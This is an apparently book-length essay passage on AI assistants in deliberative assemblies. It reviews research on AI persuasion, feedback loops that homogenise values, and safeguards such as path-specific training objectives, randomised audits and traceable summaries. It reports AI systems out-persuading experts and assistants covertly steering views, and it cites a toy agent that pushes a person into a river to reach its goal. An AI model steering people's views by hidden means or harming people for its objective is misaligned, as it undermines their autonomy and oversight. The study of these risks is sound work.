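In their own experiment, Xia and colleagues had students in the Netherlands discuss two climate policies, one requiring homeowners to make their buildings more energy-efficient and the other expanding wind power in the North Sea. In one session, an AI facilitator summarised the discussion and looked for common ground. In the other, an AI compared the discussion with a survey of more than 12,000 Dutch people to identify a kind of person whose view was missing, then presented that person's arguments with evidence.

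In a study by Xia and colleagues, two of the four groups became more extreme in the direction they already leaned when they used an AI that sought common ground. Most groups became more moderate when they used an AI that supplied missing views. Students also said that this second AI did more to bring in new arguments and make dissent easier. But only 16 students took part, and no group discussed a policy without AI, so the results can't show whether either assistant was better than having none. The researchers call the results descriptive rather than conclusive.

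The result is still worth following up, because summarising and finding common ground seem like the safest things an assistant could do. In a group that leans heavily one way, a faithful summary consists mostly of the majority's arguments, and repeating them may strengthen the lean. An assistant can avoid this by supplying missing views, but it could also steer the group through its choice of which views to add and how strongly to argue for them.

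AI can also be more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In one experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

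The AI's advantage over human experts seems to come from how much information it can produce quickly. After coaching, experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. Organisers could apply the same limits to an assembly's assistant, but this would make it less useful to any members who want the extra information. Many relevant facts can inform people, but they can also overwhelm them if nobody has time to check which facts the assistant left out.

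These systems were competing to persuade, whereas an assembly's assistant would normally be instructed to help. Hewitt and colleagues did not instruct their models to persuade, and found modest shifts compared with earlier research that did. Someone who secretly instructed an assembly's assistant to favour one side could probably get much larger shifts than the charity experiment found. In Spada and Vreeland's experiment, biased moderators needed only a few remarks to shift participants' views.

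Researchers could test whether AI steers groups more than people do by randomly assigning groups to a professional human facilitator, an AI facilitator or none, then comparing what the groups conclude and how closely they agree. They would also need to check whether groups with the same kind of facilitator moved in the same direction. Across a hundred groups, human facilitators' different leanings might partly cancel each other out, but copies of one AI assistant would probably share the same slant.

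## Could a shared assistant make a whole population's values more alike?

If copies of one assistant share a slant, it could grow if developers train the next version on what the assemblies conclude. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suspect that when an AI learns from many people who also learn from it, the result is first homogenisation, a loss of variety in people's views. Eventually, they suspect, this leads to lock-in, where one view has become dominant and contrary evidence or argument no longer dislodges it.

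### How the same evidence gets counted twice

In their model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the temperature of a lake. At each step, everyone takes a slightly inaccurate reading. Each person also hears the AI's estimate and combines it with her own, giving more weight to whichever estimate is more certain. The AI forms its estimate by combining everyone's latest estimates. The people never talk to each other.

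Suppose Nina's thermometer reads 18°C. She tells the AI, and its estimate moves slightly towards 18. When Nina hears that estimate, she treats it as a second opinion and becomes more confident in 18, although the estimate is partly based on her own reading. She then reports her greater confidence, and the AI counts her reading again.

Whether this does lasting damage depends on three numbers. Let *n* be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each user's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 takes the other's confidence at face value, and a weight of 0.1 discounts it tenfold. Confidence here means one divided by the variance of an estimate, a measure that adds up across independent sources. If the AI starts with confidence *C*:

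1. Each user adds λ₂ × *C* to her own confidence.
2. The AI takes λ₁ times that amount from each of the *n* users, so it gets back *n* × λ₁ × λ₂ × *C*.

Each round trip therefore multiplies the old confidence by *n*λ₁λ₂. The echo grows if

*n* × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the product is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81. Each echo of a reading is 0.81 times as strong as the one before, so the reading eventually counts about 5.3 times (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …). This makes everyone too confident, but the average still approaches the truth because every reading is eventually overcounted by the same factor.

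With both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, so each echo is 21% stronger than the last. After ten round trips, the echo of an early reading weighs 6.7 times as much as the original, and after fifty, almost 14,000 times as much. New readings carry too little weight by comparison to move the estimate much, so it settles near the value the early readings happened to give. Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold the group is certain to settle on a false value. In their numerical runs with a product of 1.1, the group did so every time.

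A false value may still be very close to the true one. In the model, people's errors are independent, so the average of the first 100 readings would usually be off by only about a tenth of one person's typical error. A serious mistake would require something that pushed many early readings in the same direction, such as a slanted first briefing.

The threshold also depends on how the AI combines its users' views. If it divides a fixed total weight of 1 among its users, λ₁ is 1/*n* and the product is λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI's stated confidence more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups grow, so a service with millions of users won't automatically cross the threshold. Giving everyone a personal AI wouldn't rule out lock-in, though. It would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, which might preserve differences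 between people while making each person harder to persuade.

### What carries over from lakes to values

The model assumes that there is a true quantity to estimate, that people keep getting fresh evidence about it, and that nobody notices the double counting. The last assumption is fairly realistic, because developers often treat users' ratings as though the AI had no influence on them, and users often treat a chatbot as a neutral third party. But people also check facts, and an AI may have knowledge that didn't come from its users. Both could bring the group's estimates back towards the truth.

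The other two assumptions are harder to apply to values. If moral realism is right, there is a truth to find, but people have no way to measure it that keeps their errors independent of their neighbours'. On the idealising account, each person may have a different right answer, so an assistant that combined everyone's views could draw people towards a compromise that was right for none of them.

If reflection creates its own answer, the group can't converge on a false one. Double counting would still be a fault, because people would mistake their own opinions, repeated back by the assistant, for other people's support and hold them more firmly than their reasons justified. Early opinions would also count for more than later ones, much as the first argument did for Ruth.

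### A hundred simulated people

To simulate this with opinions expressed in words, Qiu and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, play 100 people discussing a contentious claim from an internet forum. One claim was that population decline would be great for future generations. Another copy of the model played an authority that read everyone's opinions and broadcast a combined statement. The simulated people treated the authority as an expert on the subject and revised their opinions based on the level of trust set in their instructions.

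On all four claims, opinions became less varied and the group ended near one extreme. In a run about whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier, opinions began in two camps and averaged about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, nearly everyone was close to 0.9.

Double counting can't easily explain why the group ended up at 0.9. A group that gave too much weight to its own early opinions should have settled near 0.5, so something else, perhaps a bias in the language model, must have moved this one to 0.9. The simulated people also received no new evidence, so the run shows convergence but doesn't test whether contrary evidence could undo it. And as Flechtner's simulated assemblies showed, language models don't revise their opinions the way people do.

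### What people typed into ChatGPT's models

For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They used language models to extract concepts from the conversations and pick out the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. They then arranged all the concepts in a tree, with related ones on neighbouring branches. They measured variety by the typical size of the smallest branch containing two randomly chosen concepts. A score of 1 means the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means they are identical.

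Over the year, variety in value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues also looked for a sudden downturn in variety when the site switched to a new version of a model, since a version trained on newer human data might speed up the loss. They found a downturn at all three switches with enough data, though one of the GPT-3.5 downturns was much less clear on other measures of variety.

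They then followed the most active 1% of users to check whether individuals had changed, rather than just the mix of users. All six estimates pointed to less variety after version changes, but only two were statistically significant, and the estimate for their preferred measure was not one of them (*p* = 0.07).

Even a clear fall would be hard to interpret. The analysis records which subjects came up, not what people thought about them, so two users who argue opposite sides on abortion look alike, and two who share a moral outlook but ask about different subjects look different. People may also have begun to use the chatbot for a narrower range of tasks. Qiu and colleagues consider whether users were dividing their work between the two models, but doubt that this explains the difference in value-laden concepts.

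The downward turns could also have another explanation, because a new version can differ from the old one in many ways. If it declined more political requests, for example, people might stop making them, and variety would drop on the day of the switch even if the company had never trained on users' messages. To isolate the loop's effect, a company could randomly assign users to two versions that differed only in whether their training included recent conversations. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and think AI companies are best placed to run randomised studies.

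### Bias that grows on the way round

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified sets as more sad 65% of the time.

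New participants answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before doing the task alongside the network, and 61.4% of the time in their last block with it. In that block they answered before seeing the network's answer to the same faces, so they weren't simply copying it.

The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a 3% tilt towards sadness, the tilt stayed at 3%. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it classified every picture as "more sad". This is a sensible strategy for a system scored on accuracy. If 53% of the labels are "sad" and nothing in the pictures predicts which, always answering "sad" is right 53% of the time, while copying the 53–47 split is right about 50% of the time. For the same reason, a system trained to predict people's answers to a moral question could end up never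 giving the answer that 47% of them chose.

Chains made up only of people didn't amplify the bias. Participants' bias also grew, though less, when they believed that the network's answers came from a person or that people's answers came from an AI, so both the answers and their label mattered.

In a different task, people judged the direction of moving dots, and an accurate algorithm made them more accurate. Participants thought it had influenced them more than a biased algorithm had, although the two effects were equally large. Asking assembly members how much an assistant influenced them may therefore reveal little.

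These experiments completed only part of the loop, because nobody trained another network on the final participants' answers. The questions about faces and dots also had correct answers, so the researchers could call the change a bias. In a further experiment that came closer to social attitudes, Glickman and Sharot showed people Stable Diffusion images of financial managers, 85% of which depicted White men. Afterwards, people were more likely to choose a White man when asked who was most likely to be a financial manager.

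### Would different assistants preserve variety?

Choosing assistants from different companies may not protect towns from a shared slant, because different models can give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests, collecting 50 answers per request from each model. It compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Similar texts score close to 1. When the same model answered the same request repeatedly, average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

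Answers to unrelated requests are a poor baseline for those numbers. They score only 0.1 to 0.2, and any two people who stick to the subject would score higher. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed data from 43 of the models and compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested. *More Is Not More* (2026) adds that distance between embeddings can reflect framing or supporting detail as well as different opinions.

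Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the original study never measured how varied people's answers would be. When asked for a metaphor involving time, the models mentioned a river in 90% of their answers. That might reflect a loss of variety, or the models might have learned a metaphor that people have favoured since Heraclitus.

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 short essays by invited writers on 195 questions in the *New York Times* with essays by five language models on the same questions. Of the human essays, 65.3% made a main argument that no other writer in the debate made, compared with 3.4% of the models' essays. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models advised keeping up basic hygiene but no longer pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued this, while others wrote about religious purification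 or the history of advertising.

The gap is very large, although editors presumably invited some of those writers because they would disagree, so ordinary citizens might be less varied. Asking the models for diverse answers helped, but a typical model still covered only about half of the distinct human arguments. All five models together found 98% of the arguments that several people had made and 68% of those that only one person had made. An assembly that used several assistants to gather arguments would probably still miss more of the unusual arguments than the common ones.

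### Wording, opinions and values

Models that write alike don't necessarily make people think alike. In Ruth's assembly on donated kidneys, three different things could become more uniform:

| What becomes alike | What it would look like | What researchers have found |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Members' statements sound the same, whichever rule they favour | Good evidence that writing converges |
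| Opinions | Most members favour the same rule | Assistants can shift opinions; less evidence that they reduce variety |
| Values | Members give fairness and years of life the same relative weight | One experiment shifted averages; no direct measure of lost variety |

People can share an opinion without sharing the same values. For example, two members may both favour the longest-wait rule, one because she thinks it fair and the other because he distrusts doctors' predictions of how long patients will live.

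The evidence that language models make people's writing more alike is strongest for wording. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises an analysis of 880,000 texts in which language models made the writing more uniform but left the core content the same. According to *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), Indian participants who used a language model to write about subjects such as food produced essays more like those of Americans.

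Changes in wording can also alter what a text says. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave language models 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed, along with an expert's comments on each. When the students revised their own essays, they made small changes in various directions. The models made larger changes that pushed the essays in a common direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student wrote that America may not be ready for self-driving cars, and a model added "until we can implement them efficiently", which turned an objection to the cars into an argument for delaying them.

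Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let a randomly chosen 55 use a language model. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side. But participants chose how much to use the model, and those without a firm view may have been more inclined to let it write for them. A neutral essay also doesn't show that the writer's own view has changed.

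Other studies measured opinions directly. In one experiment described in the review of homogenising effects, people wrote with a slanted model, and their later survey answers moved towards its slant. But opinions can shift without becoming more alike. In the DeliberationBench study, average opinions shifted while the gap between the parties barely changed.

The same problem affects the most direct evidence on values. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each discussed the dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One argued from moral rules that hold regardless of the consequences, and the other for whatever produces the most well-being overall. People moved towards the principles of the chatbot they used, and the two groups ended up 0.9 standard deviations apart on rule-based moral inclinations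 and almost 1.0 apart on consequence-based ones. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.5 and 0.7.

This is good evidence that a chatbot built to argue for a moral theory can shape people's moral judgements for at least two weeks. It is less clear whether their general values changed, because the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas and people may have remembered some of the arguments. A second experiment did find effects on how people judged social and political policies. But neither chatbot was an ordinary assistant, and the reported shifts are group averages, which don't show whether people who used the same chatbot became more alike. The shifts do suggest that widespread use of two chatbots with opposed principles would move people's judgements further apart, while a single chatbot used by everybody would move them in the same direction.

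### When is agreement a loss?

Some convergence is desirable. If people in fifty towns learned how battery hens live, and most of the towns then voted to ban the cages, opinions across the country would vary less, but few people would want the old disagreement back for its own sake.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that a population needs variety to solve problems and correct its errors. They compare a shared source of AI advice to an "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm and society can be worse off even though each decision becomes more accurate. They don't think homogenisation is inevitable, because it depends on how many companies supply the models, how similar those models are, how far they adapt to each user, and how closely people follow their advice. AI may also increase variety by giving information to people who previously couldn't get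 it.

Organisers could compare groups that reflected separately to tell whether agreement comes from good reasons or a shared assistant. For example, 60 groups could consider the kidney question, 20 with assistant A, 20 with assistant B and 20 with none. If 18 of the A groups favour the longest-wait rule and 18 of the B groups favour the most-years rule, while the unassisted groups split evenly, the agreement within each assisted set probably comes from its assistant. If 18 groups in every set favour the same rule, the assistants are unlikely to be the cause, though all 60 groups could share a human prejudice.

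The hardest result to interpret would be that A and B groups agree with each other but unassisted groups don't. Both assistants might have supplied an important fact that the other groups lacked, or both might have the same slant, since models often produce the same arguments. Organisers could test this by giving the unassisted groups any facts the assistants had supplied, in a neutral form and from another source, and seeing whether they moved to the same conclusion.

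Organisers could also test whether the agreement still depends on reasons. Suppose members favour the longest-wait rule because they have heard that doctors can't predict how long a transplant patient will live, and a reliable method of prediction then appears. If that was their real reason, some of them should reconsider. If nobody does, the view may be locked in, or members may have other good reasons for it. Asking members to explain their position separately, without the assistant, would help to show which is true. In Kim and colleagues' essays, 41% of the supporting points were unique among human writers who made the same main argument, compared with 9% among the models. This suggests that people who reach a conclusion by thinking for themselves will support it in varied ways. If members all gave the same few reasons in the same order, organisers should suspect that the assistant had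 supplied them.

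## What would keep an assistant from steering, and at what cost?

Organisers who suspect that an assistant supplied everyone's reasons can throw out the result, but they still need a way to run the next assembly. They and the assistant's developers can add safeguards in training, in the records of people's views, during the discussion, and when somebody acts on the conclusion. Hardly anyone has tried these safeguards in real assemblies.

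### Training an assistant not to use people as a means

In the assembly of one hundred, the choice of briefing could affect approval in two ways:

- briefing → quality of the work → approval
- briefing → members' views → approval

Each arrow means "affects". Developers want the assistant to raise approval through better work, but scoring it on mean approval also rewards it for changing members' views. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a score that gives no credit for the change in views. Under the theory they use for such diagrams, a system can have an incentive to control something only if arrows lead from its action to that thing and on to its score. Their method removes the arrow from the briefing to members' views only when calculating the score, so the real members remain free to change their minds.

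Developers would first choose a default, such as a briefing in random order, and estimate what views members would hold after it. They would then score every other briefing as if members held those views. Suppose the default leaves the assembly split 60–40, and the assistant can choose among three briefings:

| Briefing | Gain in approval from clearer work | Members moved from X to Y | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
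|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| B | None | 30 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.03 | 30 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

If only A and B are available, ordinary training favours B and the path-specific score favours A. If C is also available, both favour C, and 30 members still change sides. The assistant now moves them as a side effect of writing clearly, though that may not reassure people who held X.

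Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They designed the method for "delicate" parts of the world, where it is hard to specify a good outcome and easy to cause a bad one on purpose. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also stable, so that accidental influence rarely does harm. They compare such a part to a puzzle box that opens under pressure in the right places but survives careless handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. Ruth's views about kidneys aren't stable, because she accepts whichever argument she hears first.

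The method differs from holding people to their initial views. In one of the paper's examples, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path beside a river. The long path earns 1 point, and the short one earns 10, but only if the person is out of the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. A path-specific agent takes the long path, because its score is calculated as if the person stays put. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. Similarly, if a guest speaker persuaded 30 members, a path-specific assistant could serve their new views. It could also end up serving views that it had itself changed by accident.

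Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. They treated users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate, since a site may reasonably earn return visits through good service. Interests drifted less than under ordinary training, accuracy was about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, slowed the drift at first but eventually led to more of it. The simulated users come to like whatever they see, so no method stopped the drift, and even random recommendations changed them.

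The extra computing is probably the smallest burden on developers. They also have to estimate what people would have thought under the default. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments alone can't settle this once effects extend beyond a single step, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions. Developers also have to draw the diagram, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that it is often unclear which elements and arrows are right for a real training setup. In an assembly on farming, for example, a developer could treat members' understanding of how hens live as part of the quality of the work or part of their views. If it counts as a view, the assistant gets no credit for teaching members about hens' lives.

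Carroll and colleagues' penalty for leaving a trusted range of preferences would apply to briefing C, because it penalises the shift itself, but it would also apply to an accurate briefing about hens. Developers can therefore remove an assistant's incentive to change people's preferences without preventing the change, or they can discourage the change and also prevent some learning.

### Records from before the assistant, and groups without it

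Organisers can ask members for their views before the assistant says anything, and record with each later view what help the member had. This takes little effort. If developers want to train a successor to the assistant on the assembly's conclusions, they can train one version on the earlier views and another on the later ones, and see where the two differ. The records will be incomplete if members consult chatbots at home.

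Members might have changed their views without help, so organisers also need to assign some groups at random to work without the assistant. An audit that could reliably detect a shift as large as the 5.5-point drop in Parisi and colleagues' charity experiment would need, in each arm,

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

groups, where *d* is the shift and *s* is the standard deviation between groups that received the same treatment. The figure 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of size *d*. If *s* is 20 points, *n* is 2 × 7.85 × 400 / 30.25, or about 208.

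These are groups, not people, because members of a group influence one another and so don't count as independent evidence. With groups of three, the two arms need 1,248 people. With assemblies of one hundred, they need 41,600, which no organiser could afford. The 20 points is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Audit | Groups in each arm |
|---|---|
| Shift of 5.5 points, standard deviation of 20 | 208 |
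| Same shift, standard deviation of 10 | 52 |
| Shift of 2.75 points, standard deviation of 20 | 831 |
| Shift of 5.5 points on any of nine questions, corrected for nine tests | 346 |

An audit of averages could miss homogenisation, so organisers should also compare how much the groups in each arm differ from one another. If groups' results follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, 208 groups in each arm would usually be enough to detect a fall in the standard deviation from 20 points to about 16.5. Neither comparison would reveal manipulation, so someone would also have to read the transcripts and check the facts.

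Unassisted groups will become harder to find. Once most people use chatbots every day, even an assembly without an assistant will consist of people whom similar assistants have influenced. If everyday use has already given them half of the 5.5-point shift, the difference between the arms is only 2.75 points, and the audit needs 831 groups in each arm. If they already have 80% of the shift, the difference is 1.1 points and the audit needs about 5,190 groups in each arm. If they have all of it, an audit of any size will find no difference, and organisers might take this as proof that the assistant is harmless.

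Organisers could recruit only people who avoid chatbots and give a random half of them an assistant. The comparison would be fair, but the result might not apply to anyone else, since people who avoid chatbots may also respond to them differently. Recording people's values now, while unassisted people are still common, would help future auditors more. But these records would become outdated, and Tomašev and colleagues' model shows the danger of treating an old record of values as the right answer. It is safer to use the records to spot changes that need explaining than to train an assistant to restore the old values.

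### Recording reasons as well as votes

An audit would be easier to interpret if the record included why people held their views. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", structured records that limit what can count as a value and show how one value supports another. In a list of preferences, two groups that rank free speech and moderation in opposite orders seem to differ only in taste, even if one wants people to find the truth through open argument and the other wants to protect people's dignity. Plain text can include these reasons, but Edelman and colleagues think it is too vague to distinguish values from slogans or to guide a system in new situations.

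For a kidney assembly, a structured entry might record that Ruth favours the longest-wait rule because she values equal treatment and thinks the rule treats patients equally, since nobody can buy a shorter wait. It might also record that she first heard this argument in the assistant's briefing. If it later turned out that wealthy patients could join the list earlier, organisers would know which members to ask again. Edelman and colleagues hope that such records will help distinguish a change of values that someone would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation.

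They describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. If the assistant conducts the interviews, a member who can't explain her view may also accept the first good reason it offers, and the record will then show a well-supported value that the assistant supplied. Organisers could have people conduct the interviews instead, at considerable expense, or ask members to write down their reasons before the assistant interviews them.

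### Several assistants, in varying order

Giving a group several assistants helps only if their slants differ. Suppose each assistant typically shifts a charity's share by 5.5 points, some up and some down, and that a group with five of them moves by the average. If the slants are unrelated, the typical shift falls to 5.5 / √5, or about 2.5 points. If the slants have a correlation of *ρ*, it is

5.5 × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / 5).

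With *ρ* at 0.8, the typical shift is still 5.0 points, so the four extra assistants have achieved very little.

The known similarity between different models' answers doesn't give a value for *ρ*, because two texts can resemble each other and still favour different sides. But the six models in DeliberationBench had very similar effects on opinion, so coming from different companies isn't good evidence that assistants are independent. Organisers would do better to test several assistants on the same question and choose ones that move people in different directions, or to include a briefing that people wrote without AI. Members would then have more to read, and each assistant audited separately would require another 208 groups.

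Rotating the order of the arguments takes much less work. Five arguments can be ordered in 120 ways, but five of those orders are enough to put each argument first in a fifth of the groups. In Ruth's assembly, rotation would stop the assistant from choosing the kidney rule by accident, though it wouldn't show which rule to adopt. If the vote closely followed the order, everyone could see that members' reasons hadn't settled the matter. Rotation can't correct the choice or wording of the arguments, though.

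### Summaries that members can trace and challenge

If a summary contains a sentence that nobody recognises, members should be able to find out where it came from. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) describes a way to trace each clause. Suppose a summary of the kidney discussion includes the words "members doubt doctors' predictions". The system compares that clause with everything members wrote and finds the closest matches, perhaps comments by Ana and Ben. It then deletes those comments and writes the summary again. If the clause disappears, those comments probably caused it. If the clause remains, it may come from someone else or from the language model.

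Members could look up the sources of a clause or see where their own comments had ended up, with an estimate of how sure the system was. This tracing doesn't reveal what a summary leaves out, so Zaghouani adds a penalty for "erasure". Each important criticism adds to the penalty its importance multiplied by one minus its similarity to the nearest clause, so a criticism with an importance of 1 and a similarity of 0.3 adds 0.7. Each summary would also have to include at least one minority criticism and a line naming any remaining conflict of values.

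A member who thought a clause misrepresented her could challenge it. Zaghouani suggests three challenges per person in each round, and more for people whose views are rare. Someone in a cluster with 10% of the participants, for example, would get nearly five. People, not the system, would ratify or veto the final text. If each of 100 members used three challenges and each took five minutes to resolve, a single round would take 25 hours.

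Zaghouani offers the scheme as a blueprint for others to test. One likely difficulty is that language models rarely write the same summary twice, so a clause might disappear by chance, and the system would have to repeat the deletion many times to be sure of the cause. A more serious limit is that the scheme traces a clause only as far as what a member wrote. This protects members from misrepresentation, but it can't show whether the assistant had already influenced what they wanted to say. For example, a clause may faithfully reflect something Ruth wrote, but she may have written it because the assistant had opened with argument P.

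### Practice without help

Members can challenge an assistant only if they can still reason without it. DemNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* compares skills such as listening, weighing evidence and reaching a shared judgement to muscles that weaken without use. It borrows a test from David Krakauer, who distinguishes tools that strengthen an ability from tools that replace it. Someone trained on an abacus, for example, can still do arithmetic without one. An assembly could apply the same test by running a session without the assistant and seeing how well members managed.

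DemNext accepts AI help with transcription, translation and scheduling, which saves time and barely affects anyone's skills. Having AI write the first draft of a summary takes away some practice, but may be worth it if members then question the draft. Having AI make sense of the discussion defeats the purpose, in DemNext's view, because that work is what makes the exercise deliberation. DemNext also objects to simulated populations, since nobody learns anything when a model predicts what the public would think. That objection would apply to Leike's simulated panels even if their predictions were perfect.

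Research on citizens' assemblies supports part of this argument. Participants tend to become more tolerant of other people's political views and to talk about politics more afterwards. DemNext acknowledges that there is much less evidence about whether AI weakens these skills, and that for most tools it has to reason from general principles. It also leaves open what to do if a tool produces a better recommendation that members understand but couldn't have reached themselves. If organisers held sessions without the assistant before it joined, those sessions would also supply the unassisted views that an audit needs.

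### What developers' rules cover

Most organisers will use an assistant that a large company trained, so they also depend on the company's rules. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. In the October edition, OpenAI (2025) promises not to allow the models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation, for undermining human autonomy", or for eroding participation in civic processes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 revision of the Spec that covers teenagers, false premises and models' limitations, and mention no change to that promise.

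Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude is more specific about influence. Anthropic wants Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion. It counts selective emphasis as deception when the aim is to create a false impression. It also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking and to remember that it talks to very many people at once, so nudging them towards its own views could make a whole society's views more alike. Anthropic tells Claude that influence it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing is a warning sign.

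Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic makes balance compulsory. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes objectivity as a default that explicit instructions can override, although OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions of its own to compromise it in ChatGPT. Anthropic lets businesses turn off balanced perspectives, for example for debate practice. There are good reasons for this flexibility, but an organiser could use it to make the assistant favour one side, and members usually can't see the organiser's instructions. Organisers can address this with very little effort by publishing the instructions in full.

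Rules also have to affect what models do. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that developers should explain how they get models to follow their published rules and report how well the models do so. OpenAI has begun to report its models' compliance. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations about 225 points in the Model Spec, with another model as the grader. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. *SpecEval* (2025), which tested 16 models from six developers, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but did worse on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation.

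We can learn little about steering from these figures. Guo and Wolfe used fewer than three conversations for each point, tested only simple everyday situations, and warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously. More importantly, a grader who reads one conversation at a time can't see a pattern across many. For example, if an assistant opened every kidney briefing with argument P, each briefing could still be accurate, complete and fully compliant.

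A developer could check for this by requesting the same briefing 1,000 times and counting which argument came first. If the order were random, P would come first about 469 to 531 times in 95% of such tests. The test needs no volunteers and would take an afternoon. It would measure slant in the text, but not the effect on readers. Readers don't always move in the direction of what they read, as the Habermas Machine's statements showed.

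### When to act on a conclusion

None of these measures would catch everything, so it matters how hard a conclusion would be to undo. A hospital could adopt a kidney rule for two years, publish the strongest objections to it, and ask a new assembly to review it. A company that had trained a chatbot on an assembly's conclusions could keep the previous version. But if somebody used the conclusions to set the goals of a machine that nobody could later correct, a second assembly could not change those goals. Organisers could demand stronger evidence for uses that are harder to reverse, much as Yudkowsky asked for stronger agreement before an AI did anything specific.

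Provisional conclusions can still become permanent by habit. After two years under the longest-wait rule, people may think of it as the fair way, and an assistant trained on the first assembly's votes may have told them so. If the second assembly agrees with the first, that is weaker confirmation than it looks. Organisers could use a different assistant for the review, or none, and present the rejected rule as an option that is still open rather than a departure from normal practice.

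Delay can do harm too. Edelman and colleagues count slow renegotiation among the main reasons institutions fail to serve what people value, because regulation takes years or decades while technology changes quickly. An audit with hundreds of groups might finish after the developer had replaced the assistant it was testing. A hospital that waits for better evidence keeps using its old rule, which may be worse than either new one, and patients who miss a kidney in the meantime can't recover the years they lose.

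Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what people do with it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an assistant has led a town to the wrong permanent decision, which would do 100 units of harm by whatever measure the town cares about. If a year's audit would catch half of such mistakes, it would prevent 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 units of harm on average, so it is worth doing if the year's delay does 3 units of harm. If the town only waits, or consults the same assistant again, it will probably catch nothing and still suffer the 3 units of harm from the delay.

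Withholding help can also leave people with mistakes that an assistant would have corrected. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* lists cognitive and social obstacles to good discussion, and others caused by the design and business of online platforms, and argues that AI could reduce all of them. If an assistant helped groups as much as the AI facilitators did in the candidate-selection experiment, the 208 unassisted groups in an audit would make about 50 more wrong decisions than they would have with its help. Those errors hardly matter in a practice exercise, but they would be hard to justify if each group's decision affected real patients.

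Organisers can reduce what the unassisted groups lose by running audits on practice questions, or by giving every group the same checked facts and withholding only the conversation with the assistant. But if organisers supply the facts, the audit no longer measures how the assistant's choice of facts affects people, and much of its influence may come from that choice. They could instead have the unassisted groups record a first conclusion, then let them use the assistant and revise it. The audit could still compare conclusions reached with and without the assistant, and every group would have help with its final decision.
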